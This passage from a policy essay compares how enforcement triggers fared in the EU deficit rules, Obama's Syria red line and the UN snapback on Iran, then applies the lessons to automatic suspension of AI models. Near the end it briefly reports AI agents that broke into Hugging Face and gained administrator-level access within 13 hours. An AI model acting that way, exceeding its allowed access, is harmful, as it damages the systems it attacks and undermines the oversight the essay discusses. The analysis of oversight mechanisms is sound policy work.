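The Council had written the rules to make governments reduce their deficits even when it was inconvenient, but it abandoned them when they first applied to the two largest economies in the euro area. Growth had been weaker than forecast, and the Council said this had made the original deadlines impossible to meet. The Commission did not dispute the economic case for allowing more time.

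The Commission sued, and on 13 July 2004 the Court annulled the agreement to suspend the procedure, because the Council had set terms that were not in the treaty and had changed its earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission. But the Court refused to overturn the failed votes, because without the required majority the Council had taken no decision, and no rule treated an expired deadline as a decision. The procedure therefore did not advance unless the Council voted for it, however long a country stayed above the limit.

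The Court said the Commission could bring a case for failure to act instead, but it did not decide whether the Council could be required to adopt a decision against a country that kept ignoring its recommendations. The economist Daniel Gros told the broadcaster VOA that the Council would still make the final decision on fines. The day after the judgment, the Commission decided to make no further recommendations on the two countries until the autumn, according to European Voice's *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*. Neither country paid a fine. In 2005 EU governments loosened the rules by allowing more exceptions and longer deadlines.

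After the debt crisis that began in Greece, the EU adopted a regulation in November 2011 that changed how countries using the euro are fined. A fine that the Commission recommends stands unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. A country's allies would therefore need a qualified majority to block a fine, whereas in 2003 a minority was enough to protect a country. The normal fine for failing to correct a deficit is 0.2% of GDP.

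The new rule's main test came in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. The Commission then recommended a fine of zero, citing the two countries' difficult economic circumstances and their promises to comply, and the Council let the recommendation stand. The Commission had also been lenient with larger countries. When asked that year why France had received more time, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker answered, "because it is France". The reform had made it harder for ministers to block a fine but had given the Commission more reason to avoid proposing one. The EU does not appear to have fined any country for an excessive deficit.

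### The American red line on Syrian chemical weapons

On 20 August 2012, when a reporter asked about Syria's chemical weapons, President Obama said his red line was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his "calculus". He did not specify what quantity would count, who would establish the facts or what the United States would do. Whether the line had been crossed was a matter of judgment, no response had been agreed, and none would follow unless he acted.

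The White House concluded on 13 June 2013 that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale and had killed 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising the opposition more support, including military support. On 21 August, a much larger attack with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus. The American government put the death toll at 1,429.

The United States and Britain prepared air strikes. On 29 August the House of Commons rejected the British government's motion on military action by 285 votes to 272, even though the motion promised a second vote before British forces took part. Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval, though he said he had the legal authority to act without it. A Senate committee approved a resolution by 10 votes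 to 7, but support in the House of Representatives looked weak, and neither chamber held a final vote.

The risks of a strike would have fallen on people who had no part in setting the red line. A strike might have drawn American forces into another long war and killed Syrian civilians. Many voters in both countries also remembered the mistaken intelligence that had preceded the invasion of Iraq. Obama could reasonably argue that such a decision needed Congress's approval. But by asking for a vote after the condition had been met, he let legislators decide the response again, when they could see the risks of carrying it out.

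Russia then proposed a diplomatic alternative, and on 14 September it reached an agreement with the United States that Syria would give up its chemical weapons under international supervision. The UN Security Council made the plan binding on 27 September. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014.

People still disagree about whether this counts as enforcement. Obama did not carry out the response he had announced, which may have led other governments to doubt American threats. But a few days of air strikes would probably not have removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and Syria had little reason to surrender them without the threat. Syria still had some of its ability to make chemical weapons after the deal, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Three days later, President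 Trump ordered a missile strike on a Syrian airbase without a vote in Congress.

### The Iran snapback

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. American and European negotiators feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the limits. Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, said they would therefore design a "snapback" that required no vote and no Russian or Chinese support, according to The Moscow Times' *US aims to make Iran nuclear deal immune to Russian, Chinese veto* (2015).

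Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains how the mechanism worked:

1. A participant in the deal that believed Iran was in "significant non-performance" could take the matter to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If the dispute continued, the participant could notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day clock.
3. If no member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.
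4. Unless the Council adopted such a resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions returned automatically.

Keeping the sanctions lifted required a resolution that any permanent member could veto, so no member could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Whether the condition had been met was still a matter of judgment, but each participant could decide it alone. At the UN, the British representative argued that a participant only had to give notice of what it *believed* was significant non-performance (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*).

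The United States was the first to try to use the snapback, in August 2020. Most other Council members dismissed the attempt because President Trump had taken the country out of the deal two years earlier. According to Crisis Group, American diplomats unsuccessfully lobbied Indonesia and Niger, which held the Council's presidency in August and September, to propose the resolution so that the United States could veto it. As in *Bowsher*, the dispute over who had the authority to act came before any dispute over whether the condition had been met.

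On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany gave notice. They said that Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, and had enriched some of it to 60%, above the permitted 3.67%. South Korea, as the Council's president, proposed the required resolution on 8 September. The three governments offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they judged its response insufficient.

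On 19 September, four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. On 26 September the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to wait six months, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

Under the Council's ordinary rules, a resolution needs nine votes and no veto. The nine members that opposed further relief would have been just enough to meet the vote threshold for new sanctions, but Russia and China would have vetoed them. The same fifteen countries, with the same opinions, would therefore have produced the opposite result under a different default.

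The response was slow even though the snapback was available. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and the three European governments started the formal dispute procedure in January 2020 but then suspended it. They waited more than five years before they used the snapback, partly because the threat was useful in negotiations. By then they had to decide whether to use it before it expired on 18 October 2025. *The Countdown to Prevent Another Iranian Nuclear Crisis Just Began* (Grajewski, 2025) adds that they wanted to finish before Russia took over the Security Council's presidency in October.

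The return of UN sanctions hurt Iran most. Grajewski expected the harm to be more political than economic, because American sanctions already blocked most of Iran's trade. The advocacy group NIAC argues in *Snapback Sanctions* that the measures restrict access to food and medicine and fall hardest on ordinary Iranians. The European governments suffered little direct harm, but they risked losing what remained of international inspection. Iran responded by moving to suspend its new agreement with the UN's nuclear inspectors, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* indicates.

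Restoring the sanctions also proved easier than policing them. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the snapback revived an expert panel to report violations, but the Council had to approve its members by consensus and never did. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate. The sanctions remained in force, according to *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026).

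### What went with enforcement

The four cases contain at least seven separate decisions.

| Decision | Default if nobody acted | Who could pull the trigger | Who would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cuts, 1986 | Cuts | Comptroller General | Federal workers and programmes | Cuts took effect |
| US cuts, 1990 | Cuts | President's budget office | Federal workers and programmes | Congress replaced the targets |
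| US cuts, 2013 | Cuts | Set by law after the committee failed | Federal workers and programmes | Cuts took effect, and Congress eased them within a year |
| France and Germany, 2003 | No sanction | Finance ministers | French and German taxpayers | No sanction |
| Spain and Portugal, 2016 | Commission's recommendation | European Commission | Spanish and Portuguese taxpayers | Fine of zero |
| Syria, 2013 | No strike | President, who asked Congress | American forces and Syrian civilians | Disarmament deal |
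| Iran, 2025 | Sanctions | Any remaining participant | Iran | Sanctions returned |

In all three cases where the promised response took effect, it did so by default. The best evidence that this mattered comes from the Security Council, where the institution and the dispute were the same in both years. In September 2025 the sanctions returned with nine members in favour. A year later eleven members voted to keep the monitoring panel, but it lapsed because renewing it required a resolution that Russia and China could veto. A law that automatically suspends an AI model but requires a new vote to fund the inspectors could lose its inspectors in the same way.

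Making a response the default did not save it once it became too painful. Congress discarded its deficit targets in 1990 and raised its spending caps in 2013, and the European Commission avoided the fine by recommending that it be zero. The responses that held had also been written in full beforehand. The American cuts followed a formula, and the sanctions on Iran were in resolutions that the UN Security Council had adopted years before. Obama had promised only that his calculation would change, so others could substitute a response they preferred.

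Triggers also worked better when the people enforcing them did not suffer the consequences. The European governments could restore sanctions on Iran with little direct harm to their own voters. The finance ministers of 2003, by contrast, were judging colleagues who would later judge them, and members of Congress were voting on cuts in their own districts. An AI minister whose government relies on a leading company for tax revenue, hospital software and military planning is much closer to the finance ministers' position.

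The snapback's expiry date worked because the three governments that used it in 2025 wanted to keep the power and were about to lose it, after Iran had refused their terms for an extension. An expiry date can also keep a trigger from being used, if the people who hold the power would be relieved to see it lapse.

### How far the comparison goes

These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot establish what makes governments keep their promises. Triggers that officials apply quietly attract less attention than dramatic failures, so a representative sample might show governments keeping their promises much more often. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the default. Iran had few allies on the Security Council and had just been at war with Israel, while France and Germany were among the EU's most powerful members. Those differences might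 explain the results even if the default had no effect. Governments may also accept an automatic response mainly when they already intend to carry it out.

Enforcement did not guarantee success, either. The 2013 cuts took effect but hit useful and wasteful programmes alike. Sanctions on Iran returned, but inspectors gained no better access to its uranium. The threat against Syria was not carried out, yet it led to the removal of most of the country's declared chemical weapons.

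AI also differs from these fields in how fast a trigger may need to work. The fastest of these procedures, the snapback, took 30 days, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face gained administrator-level access within 13 hours. An automatic response that took effect in hours would begin before its opponents could organise, though they could still end it soon afterwards, as Congress did with the flight delays. H.R. 9917 and the FRONTIER Act both use the weaker default, since neither restrains a model until the Secretary makes a finding.

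An automatic but temporary suspension of a hosted AI model is easier to defend than an automatic air strike, because a government can reverse the suspension if it was a mistake. The company can restore access within a day of the order ending, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But waiting may do more harm with AI than it did with deficits. No government can recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded its weights, whereas France and Germany could still reduce their borrowing in a later year.

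The promise would also become harder to keep over time. In the example with backups, the government's decision depended on what customers had done before the trigger was met. As more hospitals, banks and ministries come to depend on a model without having an alternative, a shutdown becomes more disruptive and the threat of one less believable. A government would therefore find it easiest to act soon after a model's release, as the Commerce Department did in June when it ordered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn after three days.
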